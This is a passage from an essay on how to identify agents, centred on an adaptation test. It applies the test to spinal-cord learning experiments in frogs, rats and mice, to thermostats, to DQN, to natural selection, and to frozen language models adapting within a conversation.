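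Everitt was more modest about practical uses. When a commenter under zac_kenton's post asked how much computation the approach would need, he replied that the work was mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, since ideas such as influence, incentives and agency all build on causality. He considered it "almost irrelevant" whether practical algorithms for causal inference exist.

This is compatible with Carey's view that the definition mainly shows how hard agents are to identify, since he was asking how to apply it to a physical system. The paper gives a good answer for a mouse in a box, because an experimenter can move the cheese, sand the ice and run as many rounds as she likes. Carey's complaint is stronger when people disagree about what the policy is, or when nobody knows how to let the system find out that its actions have new effects.

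## Applying the adaptation test to the spinal cord

A spinal cord that has been cut off from the brain still receives signals from the skin, joints and muscles below the cut, and still activates those muscles. An experimenter can therefore change the effect of a movement in a way the cord can detect. Physiologists experimented on such cords long before anyone proposed the adaptation test, but at first they were asking whether the cord was conscious.

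### Pflüger's frog and Lotze's reply

In 1853, the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger reported that decapitated frogs behave as though they had a purpose. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) describes Pflüger's most famous experiment as later textbooks taught it. The experimenter destroys a frog's brain, hangs the frog from a hook and touches its thigh with paper soaked in acetic acid. The frog wipes the acid away with one foot. The experimenter rinses the frog, waits five minutes, amputates that foot and applies the acid again. This time the frog typically wipes with the other foot, or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface.

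Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord produces consciousness independently of the brain. The philosopher Hermann Lotze replied that training before the decapitation could explain the movements. He thought the frog's nervous system had acquired complicated reflexes through this training and carried them out mechanically afterwards.

Brainless frogs cope with situations they have probably never met, which is a difficulty for Lotze. If someone lays such a frog on its back, holds one leg straight up and puts acid on that leg, the frog raises the other leg to the same odd position and wipes. This counts against Lotze only if frogs have to learn each movement separately. A frog might instead have learned or inherited a general rule for moving a foot to an irritated spot, which would also work in new positions.

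Early reports often didn't mention which parts of the brain the experimenter had destroyed, so the frog's behavior might have depended partly on the brain tissue that remained. In *Experiments in Reference to Section II. of a Paper*, Paton describes cutting a frog's cord immediately behind the skull in April 1858, then removing everything in front of the cut. When he touched the right side of its lower back with a needle, the frog passed the toes of its right hind foot over the spot, and it used the left foot for the left side. Klein adds that William Rutherford got Pflüger's result in 1871 after cutting below the medulla, the lowest part of the brain. A frog with this cut can't breathe on its own or turn over when on its back, but it still switches feet.

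The amputation changes what moving the leg achieves, as an adaptation test should, but a frog with a fixed rule could also switch feet. The rule could be "wipe with the nearer foot, and if the irritation continues, use the other one", with continued irritation as an input. To show that the rule itself had changed, Pflüger would have needed to apply the acid many more times and find that the frog came to use the remaining foot sooner. Even that result would leave some doubt, because amputation also removes the signals that the foot used to send.

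### Aiming at a moving target

Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman showed that a frog can aim its hind foot well without its brain, in "The spinal frog takes into account the scheme of its body during the wiping reflex" (*Science*, 1980). They irritated the skin of a foreleg placed in different positions. The hind foot went to wherever the irritated patch was, so its path depended on the position of the foreleg as well as on which patch was irritated.

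This is flexible behaviour, and it is more than most people would expect of a reflex. But one unchanging rule can produce it, provided that the rule has two inputs:

hind-leg movement = *f*(irritated patch, foreleg position)

Moving the foreleg changes which movement will remove the irritant, but in the formal test this is a change in an object-level variable, which the cord can detect before the hind leg moves. The effect of a given movement on an irritant at a given place stays the same. The frog is like a cook who reaches left for the salt when it is on the left and right when it is on the right, without having learned anything about reaching.

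An adaptation test would have to change the effects of the movement itself. For example, an experimenter might tie elastic to the frog's hind leg so that the usual nerve signals always carried the foot past the patch. If the frog's aim gradually shifted to compensate, and stayed shifted for a while after she removed the elastic, the rule would have changed. An immediate correction on the first trial would again be ambiguous, because signals from the stretched elastic could be another input to *f*.

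### Shocks that depend on the leg

In 1962 the zoologist Adrian Horridge published an experiment that did change the effects of a movement. He removed the heads of cockroaches and locusts, which left intact the nerve centres in the thorax that control the legs, and tested the insects in pairs. The first insect received a shock whenever it lowered its leg into a bath of salt water. The second was on the same circuit, so it was shocked at the same moments, whatever its own leg was doing. When Horridge later let each insect's own leg control its shocks, the insects that had been in control before received fewer shocks than the others.

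James Grau, a neuroscientist at Texas A&M University, adapted this design for rats whose spinal cords had been cut off from their brains. In *Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord*, Grau, Barstow and Joynes (1998) compared "master" rats, which received a shock to one hind leg whenever they extended it, with "yoked" rats, which received shocks regardless of where their legs were.

*Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2012) describes an apparatus in which a rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging free. When one leg extends, an electrode on its paw touches a salt solution, and a shock is delivered to the tibialis anterior, a muscle in the shin. The shock makes the leg flex, which lifts the electrode out of the solution. The fibres that would carry pain signals to the brain are cut, so the rat feels nothing.

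Over a 30-minute session, master rats held the leg up for longer and longer, but yoked rats did not. *Sparing of Descending Axons Rescues Interneuron Plasticity in the Lumbar Cord* reports a later repetition with eight rats in each group. The two groups needed equally strong shocks to make their legs flex. The master rats' flexions lasted 37 seconds on average, and the yoked rats again failed to learn.

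The design matches the adaptation test closely:

| Adaptation test | Spinal rats |
|---|---|
| The system's output | Nerve signals that flex the leg or let it hang |
| Change what the output does | Extending the leg now brings a shock |
| Make the change detectable | Sensory nerves report both the shock and the leg's position to the cord |
| Cut the output off from its effects | A yoked rat gets the same shocks wherever its leg is |
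| Measure the policy again | Put every rat under the same conditions and record its leg |

The yoked rats serve as the second cut in Algorithm 1, which tests whether a response disappears once the output no longer has any effect. A yoked rat's muscle receives as much current as its partner's, so if the shocks merely tired or stiffened the muscle, both rats' legs should change in the same way.

The last row of the table matters because the two groups have different experiences during training, so a difference in output might only reflect a difference in input. Testing all the rats under the same conditions rules this out. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reports that when every rat could control its own shocks, those that had been masters learned faster than rats that had never been shocked. The earlier training had therefore left a lasting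 change.

Grau and colleagues had expected the yoked rats to learn about as fast as the unshocked rats in the same test, but the yoked rats failed to learn at all. Later work found that six minutes of intermittent, uncontrollable shock can block this learning a day later, even if the shocks went to the other leg or the tail. Yoked rats are therefore a poor baseline by themselves. If masters do better than their yoked partners on a later test, the masters may have learned something, or the partners may have lost the ability to learn. The third, unshocked group is meant to separate these possibilities, and *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* describes running all three groups together as well established.

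### Church's objection

Russell Church, an experimental psychologist, argued in 1964 that yoking can create a difference between groups even if neither group learns. He pointed out that random differences between partners need not cancel out, even over many pairs, because only the master's fluctuations decide when the shocks come. He and Lerner later applied the argument to headless cockroaches.

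Two mechanical legs that cannot learn can show how this happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shock immediately lifts both legs, and that each leg independently falls again after either 4 or 8 seconds, with equal probability. A shock that arrives while a leg is up restarts its timer. The master leg gets a shock as soon as it touches the solution, so it spends almost no time there. The yoked leg gets a shock only when the master leg does. One time in four, the yoked leg falls after 4 seconds while the master leg stays up for 8, so the yoked leg hangs in the solution for 4 seconds.

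| Average per minute | Master leg | Yoked leg |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks | 10 | 10 |
| Seconds in the solution | Almost 0 | 10 |
| Times the leg touches the solution | 10 | 7.5 |

An observer who measured time in the solution would conclude that the master had learned to avoid shocks. According to Grau and colleagues, a model of this kind could produce the earlier results with rats, so scientists rejected the claim that spinal neurons support such learning.

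Grau's team replied by changing the measure. For each minute of training, they calculated:

response duration = (60 − seconds in the solution) / (number of flexions + 1)

The mechanical master scores 60/11, or about 5.5 seconds, and its yoked partner scores 50/8.5, or about 5.9 seconds, so the pair of machines gives the opposite result on this measure, with the master slightly behind. Unlike the rats' scores, the mechanical master's score would not rise over the session.

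Another experiment in the 1998 paper is also hard to explain as the behavior of a machine. When Grau and colleagues delayed the start and end of each shock by 100 milliseconds, the rats no longer learned. A leg that simply jumps at every shock would have jumped a tenth of a second later and otherwise behaved much as before. The comparison between former masters and unshocked rats is even stronger evidence, because it doesn't involve the yoked partners. Shocks in general don't seem to speed up later learning, since the yoked rats had just as many and learned worse.

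I think these replies answer Church's objection for moderate shocks. They don't answer it for very strong ones, and Grau and colleagues don't claim they do. With intense shocks, the master rats responded mechanically and produced data that the machine model could explain. With weak shocks, the rats soon stopped responding. An experimenter who had used only intense or only weak shocks would have reported that the isolated cord doesn't adapt.

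### What changes, and where

*Instrumental learning within the spinal cord* (Crown, Ferguson and colleagues, 2002), the second paper of the series, tested whether the leg stayed up because of a change in the muscle, with the cord only passing signals along. Rats didn't learn if the experimenters had cut the sciatic nerve, which carries signals between the leg and the cord, or if lidocaine, an anaesthetic, had numbed the cord during training. Rats that had trained with one leg also learned faster when tested with the other, which a change confined to the first leg can't explain.

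Later results complicated this. Grau and colleagues describe rats that trained for 30 minutes before experimenters numbed the cord, cut the sciatic nerve, or removed the part of the cord that the learning requires. The leg stayed up in each case. Curare, which blocks signals from nerve to muscle, brought it down. Training seems to make the muscle more sensitive at its junction with the nerve. Pairing stimulation of the nerve with stimulation of the muscle also lengthened flexions without involving the cord.

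So the cord is needed to learn the response but not to keep the leg raised immediately afterwards. Where we draw the system's boundary therefore matters again. If the output is the nerve signal, part of the new behaviour lies outside the cord's policy, and we can't tell from leg position alone how much of the policy changed. The transfer to the other leg is better evidence of a change inside the cord.

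Experiments on mice give further evidence that the spinal cord adapts. Lavaud, Bichara and colleagues (2024), in *Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation*, used a similar form of training and switched off two types of inhibitory neuron, cells that quieten other cells. One type, near the back of the cord where sensory fibres enter, was necessary for learning. Another type near the front, the Renshaw cells, mattered for remembering. *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought*, a summary from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, reports that normal mice reached the safe leg position faster on the second day than on the first. When the researchers silenced the Renshaw cells on the second day, the mice behaved as though they had never trained. Exciting those cells instead made the mice 80% faster.

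A 2025 preprint suggests that the stimulus needn't be painful. *Spinal dI3 neurons are involved in sustained motor adaptation* used video to track the toes of mice with cut spinal cords, and stimulated a skin nerve depending on toe height, with a current low enough to activate only touch fibres. The mice came to hold their feet above a preset height. Silencing a type of excitatory neuron called dI3 stopped this. The result makes it less likely that the adaptation occurs only with damage signals.

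### Reflexes that the brain retrains

Jonathan Wolpaw and his colleagues changed the consequences of a reflex in animals whose brains were still connected to the spinal cord. They rewarded monkeys with fruit juice for making the H-reflex, the electrically triggered version of the stretch reflex, larger or smaller. *Operant conditioning of spinal reflexes* describes the procedure for rats. A rat moves freely about its cage while a computer monitors a calf muscle. Whenever the muscle's activity has stayed within a set range for about two and a half seconds, the computer triggers the reflex. For the first 10 days it only measures the response. For the next 50 days it delivers a food pellet whenever the reflex is above a certain size or, for other rats, below a certain size.

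A rat completes 2,000 to 6,000 trials a day. In 75 to 80% of rats, the reflex changes by at least 20% in the direction rewarded with food. The muscle's background activity stays constant, so tensing the leg doesn't explain the change.

This is in one way a better adaptation test than the experiments with shocks, because it compares two opposite consequences and the reflex moves in opposite directions. But the rat needs its brain to pass the test. *Corticospinal tract transection prevents operantly conditioned H-reflex increase in rats* describes rats whose corticospinal tract, the main pathway from the brain's cortex to the cord, had been cut. The researchers rewarded five such rats for larger reflexes, and at the end the reflexes averaged 94% of their original size. Six rats with a wider cut that included the tract averaged 105%. None of the eleven met the standard for success.

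The brain has to do the training, but the result is stored partly in the cord. Grau and colleagues recount that the change in the reflex remained after Wolpaw cut the trained monkeys' cords above the reflex circuit. *Metaplasticity and behavior* contrasts these monkeys with the spinal rats, whose isolated cords detect on their own how the leg's position relates to the shock.

Wolpaw's monkeys also show that Lotze's explanation was reasonable. A cord can retain habits it acquired with the brain's help, and someone who saw the animal only after the cut could think the cord had learned them without the brain. Watching an isolated cord respond well is therefore not enough to show that it can adapt on its own. The consequences have to change after the cut, as they did for Grau's rats.

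The result depends on what the experimenter includes in her model, as it did for the actor-critic program. If she leaves out the brain, the reflex arc appears to adapt to the supply of food. If she includes the brain and holds its signals fixed, the arc should stop adapting, much as it did in the rats whose tract was severed.

Such training can also help patients. *Enhancing neurorehabilitation by targeting beneficial plasticity* describes a study of 13 people with incomplete spinal injuries. Those who learned to reduce the reflex in their stiffer leg walked faster and more symmetrically. In another study, the reflex change lasted at least six months after training ended.

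### Reflexes tuned to the task

Reflexes in uninjured people can also suit the task without any training. When something suddenly stretches an arm muscle, the muscle responds in stages. *Interactions between stretch and startle reflexes produce task-appropriate rapid postural reactions* gives approximate timings for these stages. The first response begins after about 20 milliseconds, and its signal travels only through the spinal cord. The second begins after 50 to 60 milliseconds and involves the cortex. The fastest voluntary responses take 90 to 100 milliseconds. Most researchers thought any sophistication in the reflex came from the second stage.

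Weiler, Gribble and Pruszynski found in 2019 that even the first stage can help control the position of the hand. They used small pushes to bend people's elbows, which stretches the triceps, while bending the wrist one way or the other. The direction of the wrist movement determined whether the hand ended up nearer to a target or farther from it. They then had people turn the arm over, so that the same wrist movement had the opposite effect on the hand. In both orientations, the first response of the triceps matched the hand's distance from the target rather than how far the triceps had stretched.

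When the arm turned over, the effects of the movement reversed and the reflex changed appropriately. It changed at once, and the cord receives signals about the arm's orientation before the push, so the best description is a fixed rule rather than adaptation. The rule takes several joints into account, like the frog's rule for wiping. To test for adaptation, Weiler and his colleagues would have had to introduce a new relation between muscle and hand, for example with a robot that pushed the hand farther from the target whenever the triceps contracted, and see whether the first response changed over many trials.

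The brain can also adjust a spinal reflex in advance. In *Goal-dependent tuning of muscle spindle receptors during movement preparation*, people saw which of two targets they would have to reach for, waited, and then felt a robot push their hand. The sensitivity of the muscle spindles, which start the reflex, depended on the movement the person was preparing. So a person who expects a different result can alter a reflex before it begins. In this case the person's plan has adapted, and the arc has received a different input.

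### An arc, a person and a cord

**A single fixed arc** fails the adaptation test. Its connections can't change, so the effects of its output can't change its policy, however many useful inputs the policy has. Real arcs do change. They respond less to repeated weak stimulation and more after an injury, but both changes can happen whether or not the response achieves anything. In Wolpaw's animals, the arc changed in the direction that brought a reward, but only with help from the brain. So the answer to Carey's question about the reflex is that the arc has a policy, but there is no good evidence that it would adapt that policy on its own.

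**The whole person** easily passes the adaptation test, even without evidence from reflex experiments. With Wolpaw's method, people can also learn to change the strength of a stretch reflex for a reward. This doesn't make each knee jerk a decision, because the person adapts the reflex rule over weeks rather than adjusting each kick.

**The isolated cord** also passes the test in the conditions that Grau's team created. It changes a lasting rule when extending a leg starts to bring shocks, but not when the same shocks come regardless of the leg's position. The cord therefore has a stronger claim to agency than a thermostat, which keeps its rule whatever the heating does. Its claim is not clearly stronger than that of a muscle that grows with exercise, because the muscle also passes the test.

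We don't yet know how wide a range of changes the cord can adapt to. In the rats, the shock itself lifts the leg, so the cord learns to prolong a movement it was already making. Grau and colleagues accept that learning in the spinal cord is "highly prepared", meaning it builds on existing tendencies. A more demanding experiment would reward or punish opposite movements in different animals, as Wolpaw did, but with the cord already cut. Timing is another limit, since a delay of a tenth of a second abolished the learning, while a mouse looking for cheese can cope with much longer delays.

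Experiments on walking provide some evidence of a wider range. Grau and colleagues describe animals that stepped without help from the brain while an obstacle repeatedly struck the paw at the same point of the swing. The leg flexed more strongly with each encounter, and the effect persisted for several steps after the obstacle was gone. This might be adaptation to the result of lifting the foot too little, or the response might simply grow with repeated contact. Distinguishing the two would require a yoked animal, struck just as often as the first however high it lifted its foot.

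It is also unclear whether the cord responds to the effects of moving the leg or only to the shock coinciding with a particular leg position. Grau and colleagues think the rats learn because the shock always arrives with the same signals about the leg's position. If so, the cord might learn the same response from a motor that moved the leg up and down, with a shock each time the leg was extended, even though the cord had no control over the leg. The response would then survive the second cut in Algorithm 1, and the cord would no longer count as making a decision. The usual yoked rat doesn't test this, because its shocks arrive at varying leg positions.

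Finally, an isolated cord may differ from the cord in a healthy animal. Grau and colleagues report that injury can make the cord more changeable by weakening GABA, a chemical that normally restrains nerve cells. Experiments on rats whose cords were cut off from the brain therefore don't show that an uninjured rat's cord adapts in the same way while the brain controls it.

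## Deciding whether adaptation by evolution or a designer counts

A single reflex arc fails the adaptation test, but the evolution that produced it might pass. If pulling a foot away from sharp things had always made wounds worse, people would probably have inherited a different reflex. We therefore have to decide whether to test only the arc as it is now or also its evolution. The same choice arises with machines, which are easier to start with because we know who made them.

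### The thermostat and the heater that cools

A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches a heater on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. Kenton and colleagues imagine that someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. If the room is at 17 degrees, the thermostat switches the unit on, and the unit stays on as the room keeps getting colder. Unlike a rock in a widened pipe, the thermostat receives evidence that something is wrong, because it measures the temperature. But it can't use that evidence to change its rule, so it is not an agent by the paper's definition.

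If the designers had known what the unit would do, they would probably have built a thermostat that switched it on above 20 degrees instead. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. This larger system is odd because it includes engineers who may have retired years ago, and because it can adapt only by producing another thermostat, which doesn't help the people in the cold room.

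The same thing happens with trained networks. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score. For each situation *s* and action *a*, it keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the points that will follow. After each move, training adjusts that estimate in the direction of an error:

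error = *R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the change in the score, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation, and γ makes later points count for less.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that pressing left leads to a situation worth 10 points, pressing right leads to one worth nothing, neither press scores immediately, and γ is 0.9. The trained program's estimates are 9 for left and 0 for right. Someone then swaps the directions. The next time the program presses left, the error is −9, and if training corrects a tenth of each error, the estimate for left falls to 8.1. The first time it presses right, the estimate for right rises to 0.9. After seven tries of each, right has the higher estimate and the program's rule has changed.

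Engineers often stop training a game-playing program once it plays well enough. After that, the program no longer corrects how it plays, so it would keep pressing left no matter how many points it lost. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the policy it produces.

They add that people looking for goal-directed behaviour often need to include the creation process, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. This suits a developer asking what training on a different reward would produce. Someone asking what an installed program will do after its controls change should leave the creation process out, unless somebody is going to retrain the program.

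### How selection changes a reflex

Everitt extended this reasoning to living things when he called the spinal reflex "an agentic decision by evolution". Whether evolution decided anything depends on how selection works.

Suppose 1% of a population inherits a variant that makes the foot withdraw slightly faster. These individuals get fewer infected wounds and leave 5% more offspring, who inherit the variant. If inheritance is simple, the ratio of fast to slow withdrawers grows by 5% each generation, and the fast ones make up half the population after about 94 generations. If most thorns were barbed and pulling away tore the skin, the fast variant would become rarer instead.

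The population passes something like the adaptation test because its typical reflex depends on what withdrawing does. It would also pass the test's second cut, because if withdrawing had no effect on survival or reproduction, selection would not act on the reflex, whatever the thorns were like. This is why Kenton and colleagues' definition can favour Everitt's description.

But selection differs from an ordinary choice. It has no foresight, so a variant that is harmful now doesn't spread just because a later mutation would make it useful. It also depends on the variants that already exist. If every animal in the population inherited the same withdrawal speed, barbed thorns would kill some of them without changing the reflex of the rest. And the change takes many lifetimes, because an animal with the wrong reflex doesn't correct it but leaves fewer descendants than its neighbours.

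### Okasha on selection as an agent

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating evolved organisms as agents, as when biologists describe a cactus's spines as its strategy against herbivores, from treating natural selection itself as an agent. According to Robert Wilson's review of the book, Okasha considers describing them as agents well grounded for organisms but often misleading for selection.

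Okasha requires an organism to have "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. Some genes spread at the expense of the organism that carries them, which weakens this unity. Wilson objects that hardly any organism has complete unity of purpose, so it must come in degrees.

Okasha is more sceptical about selection. According to Jonathan Birch's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha holds that selection is neither an agent nor goal-directed, and that it reliably maximises a quantity only under restrictive assumptions. When those assumptions hold, a biologist can predict a trait by asking which available variant would be fittest, as though somebody were choosing. This shortcut is useful, but it isn't evidence that anybody is choosing.

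Birch repeats an example, originally from Arthur Robson, in which the shortcut fails. Animals of type A have either 1 or 9 offspring, with equal probability, and animals of type B have either 1 or 8, so an animal that wanted as many offspring as possible would choose to be type A. Suppose all A-types have the same number of offspring in a given year, depending on the weather, while each B-type's number is independent of the others'. In a large population, B-types then average 4.5 offspring every year. Over one good year and one bad year, the A-types multiply by 9 × 1 = 9 and the B-types by 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. Selection therefore spreads type B, even though no animal seeking the most offspring for itself would choose it.

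So even if we called selection an agent, an animal wouldn't necessarily inherit its goal. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light can show that they respond mainly to light, but the behaviour probably spread because of an advantage that goes along with light levels, such as avoiding predators. If we judged by ancestry, we would say that the plankton are avoiding predators, even though experiments show them following the light.

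Dennett is more willing to treat selection as an agent, which he calls "Mother Nature". Christopher von Bülow objects in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (2014) that her supposed beliefs add nothing to the explanation, because she simply does what she "desires". This is a good objection. If a woman who wants to stay dry leaves her umbrella at home because she wrongly believes the rain has stopped, we need both her desire and her belief to explain what she did. To explain the spread of a reflex, we need only its actual effects on survival and reproduction.

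### Hearts, leaves and thermometers

If a reflex inherits agency from evolution, so does a heart. Hearts would be different if animals had evolved with different blood. Leaves would be different in a different climate, and a thermometer's makers would have printed its scale upside down if the liquid inside shrank when it warmed. Hardly anyone thinks these things are agents. Butlin uses the heart as an example of something that can succeed or fail at its function without being an agent, and Birch makes a similar point about a watch.

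Restricting inherited agency to things with policies doesn't exclude hearts, leaves or thermometers, because they all follow rules from inputs to outputs. A heart beats faster when it receives certain nerve signals, many leaves close their pores in dry conditions, and a thermometer gives a reading for every temperature in its range. A defender of inherited agency could accept hearts and thermometers as very simple agents, but "agent" would then cover nearly every organ and measuring instrument, and calling a spinal reflex an agent would tell us little about it.

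Ancestry explains where the apparent purpose comes from. The reflex lifts the foot rather than pressing it down because lifting it protected earlier animals, which is a good reason to say that the reflex is *for* protection. But a function is different from a goal. Okasha, discussing the biologist Ernst Mayr, points out that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what the antlers' goal is. Similarly, a shopping list reflects what somebody wanted but has no goal of its own.

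This reply is compatible with what Kenton and colleagues wrote, since they attributed agency to the thermostat together with the process that created it. Everitt's remark that the thermostat "inherits" agency goes further, because it suggests that the thermostat itself acquires agency.

### Dretske's two kinds of cause

A distinction from the philosopher of mind Fred Dretske helps to show what went wrong between Carey and Everitt. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, Dretske (2004) explains that a triggering cause is an event that comes before an effect and regularly leads to it, while a structuring cause is what makes the trigger have that effect. When someone moves a computer mouse, the movement triggers the cursor to move. The hardware and programming are the structuring cause, because they make the mouse move the cursor rather than, say, change the volume.

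Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the distinction between triggering and structuring causes with a thermostat. A fall in temperature below 68 degrees Fahrenheit triggers the heater. It turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because someone connected the two, and that is the structuring cause. For the foot, the drawing pin is the triggering cause, and the selection that shaped the reflex is one of the structuring causes. Everitt answered Carey's questions with a structuring cause. That answer may be correct, but it doesn't show that the reflex or the ant has goals of its own.

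Dretske thought structuring causes matter to agency, but only if they involve learning by the system itself. Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. When pecking at them turns out well, that state comes to cause pecking, partly because it correlates with red pellets. Dretske discussed the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something inside the plant must track the season, but the plant didn't learn the response, so Dretske didn't count it as an action.

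Dennett asked why learning should matter more than evolution or design. Butlin finds it unsatisfying to answer only that plants and thermostats would otherwise be agents. A better reason is that learning changes the same individual that experienced the consequences of its actions. The bird's new rule came from its own pecking, whereas no gilia plant changed its rule because of how its own flowers had fared.

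Butlin himself thinks that Dretske's account admits too much, since it would count an image classifier as an agent. A classifier learns the right label for each picture, but its labels don't affect which picture it sees next. Butlin therefore requires a learning process that takes account of how outputs affect later inputs and promotes success over a series of them. DQN qualifies. Programs for slot-machine problems generally don't, because the choice of machine doesn't change the situation the player faces next. (Kenton and colleagues use just such a problem to derive their model of an agent.)

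On this account, a frozen copy of DQN is still an agent, because learning of the right kind produced the rule it follows. Butlin also accepts that a network trained to copy DQN's moves by being shown the correct answers wouldn't be an agent, even if it played exactly as DQN does.

Ludwig's objection to Dretske also applies to Butlin. Suppose we became convinced that a man had existed for only five minutes. We would still explain his behaviour by his reasons, for example that he opened the window because he wanted fresh air. Butlin disagrees about a similar case, a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, and says that it wouldn't immediately be an agent. The two approaches give different verdicts whenever a system's history and its present abilities come apart:

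| System | Did it learn its rule? | Can it still adapt? | Agent for Butlin? | Agent by the adaptation test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN during training, once it plays well | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DQN after freezing | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A newly formed replica of a person | No | Yes | Not yet | Yes |
| An installed thermostat | No | No | No | No |

The replica case is a strong reason to judge a system by its present abilities. If the replica's actions began to have different effects, it would notice and change what it did, as any other person would. Frozen DQN would do neither, although its past training still best explains why it plays so well.

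### Everitt's proper agents

Everitt's idea of a "proper agent", a system that is agentic in itself, also gives priority to what the system can do now. He thought humans qualify because we can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. This suggests a practical version of the adaptation test, in which we keep the creation process the same, change what the finished system's outputs do, and see whether the system adapts.

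"In itself" must include systems that got their abilities from something else, because evolution gave humans the ability to learn and engineers gave it to DQN. The distinction can only be between systems that adapt themselves and systems that evolution or a designer has to adapt.

Everitt returned to the subject in 2023 in *Agency from a causal perspective*, a post written with MacDermott, Fox and colleagues. The post doesn't use the term "proper agent" and treats adaptation as a matter of degree. It borrows four categories from Dennett: Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning, and Gregorian agents by learning from others. For example, a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat.

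The post also suggests measuring how fast a system adapts, by changing its environment on different timescales, and how well, by comparing its performance with and without the change. A third measure, robustness, is the range of changes to which the system adapts appropriately. Selection then counts as a very slow kind of adaptation rather than something to include or exclude. This is an improvement, but we still have to choose which system to measure. When fur thickens over many generations, the species has adapted, but no single animal has grown a thicker coat in response to the cold.

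### A rat that learns only some lessons

Mayr distinguished closed programs, in which an animal's genes fix its behaviour, from open programs, which experience can modify. Many animals have open programs with narrow limits. In "Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning" (1966), John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. Rats that later became ill avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, while rats that received electric shocks did the reverse. Gemberling and Domjan found similar selectivity in one-day-old rats in 1982, so experience with food is unlikely to explain it.

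When drinking starts to cause illness, a rat can change its rule if a taste marks the dangerous water, but it has great difficulty if only a light and a noise do. Selection probably set these limits, since spoiled food often has a distinctive taste but rarely comes with a flash of light. Within these limits the rat adapts by itself, so it is a proper agent with respect to some changes and not others. Its robustness is low compared with a person's, because a person made ill by the same water could work out that the light was the warning, or ask someone.

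The rat's adaptation is no less its own because the rat inherited limits on what it can learn. If it were, humans wouldn't be proper agents either, because there are relations people can't learn, such as those too complicated to remember.

### A frozen model in a long conversation

A language model with frozen weights can still adapt during a conversation, even though, as with frozen DQN, the numbers that training produced don't change. Suppose such a model controls the heater that cools. It can send the commands "on" and "off", and it reads the temperature after each. It sends "on" at 17 degrees and reads 16, then sends "on" again and reads 15. A capable model can then infer that the unit is cooling the room and switch it off, which the thermostat couldn't do with the same readings.

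Dherin, Munn and colleagues examined how a model can learn this way in "Learning without training" (2025). A language model processes text in a series of blocks. In each block, one layer combines the current word with the earlier text, and the next multiplies the result by a grid of weights, *W*. Let *a* be the first layer's result without the earlier text and *a* + *d* its result with it. Then:

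*W*(*a* + *d*) = (*W* + Δ*W*)*a*, where Δ*W* = (*Wd*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

At this step, including the earlier text has exactly the same effect as removing it and changing the weights by Δ*W*. We can't tell from the equation whether the model has changed its rule or applied a fixed rule to a longer input. The equation also doesn't show that a conversation gives the model one lasting set of new weights, because Δ*W* depends on *a* and therefore on the current word.

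The 2023 post puts language models in the Gregorian category, since people can teach them things in a prompt. Butlin argued in 2022 that models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because during that training their outputs don't affect their later inputs. Developers have since trained many models by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, where each output affects what the model sees next, so his argument doesn't exclude those models.

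How long a change lasts matters for the adaptation test. If we treat each command as a round and the conversation record as the system's memory, the model with its record adapts to the faulty heater. If someone deletes the record and starts a new conversation, the model will probably send "on" again at 17 degrees. That is a severe limit, but the model still differs from a thermostat because it can adapt within a conversation. Similarly, a person who can't form lasting memories may repeat the same mistake every morning and still correct it within a few minutes each time.

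## Testing whether behaviour comes from a representation of its outcome

A muscle that grows stronger with lifting passes the adaptation test, but nothing inside it represents the weight it lifts. Since an action comes before its effects, Carey asked in a comment on zac_kenton's post which of the action's causes represent those effects.

When a rat presses a lever that delivers food, its behaviour could have either of two causes. Each pellet may have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so that the rat presses when it sees the lever, without anticipating anything. Or the rat may have learned that pressing brings food, and press because it wants food. The same training could produce either cause, and the rat would behave the same way in ordinary conditions.

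### Causes that can be wrong

Something can cause behaviour without being a representation, because a representation must be capable of error and most causes aren't. For example, rain wets a pavement, and the wetness makes people walk carefully. If the water came from a burst pipe instead, a passer-by who concluded that it had rained would have a false belief, but nothing about the wet pavement itself would be false.

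Dretske's "Misrepresentation" (1986) discusses marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards, so bacteria that follow it swim away from the surface water, whose oxygen is poisonous to them. Someone holding a bar magnet above them can lead them up into this water, where they die. One could equally say that the bacteria misrepresent where the safe water is or that their magnets correctly indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

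Dretske thought a system avoids this ambiguity if it can detect the same thing in several ways and keep learning new signs of it. A dog may recognise its owner by her smell or footsteps, and later learn the sound of her new car. Since no fixed list of signs covers everything that triggers the dog's internal state, it makes more sense to say that the state stands for the owner than for the signs.

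The stretch reflex raises the same problem as the bacteria. An experimenter can use electricity to make the sensory fibres fire without stretching the muscle. Their firing could be a false sign of stretch or a correct sign that something has excited the fibres. The arc doesn't learn new signs of stretch by itself, so Dretske's solution doesn't apply.

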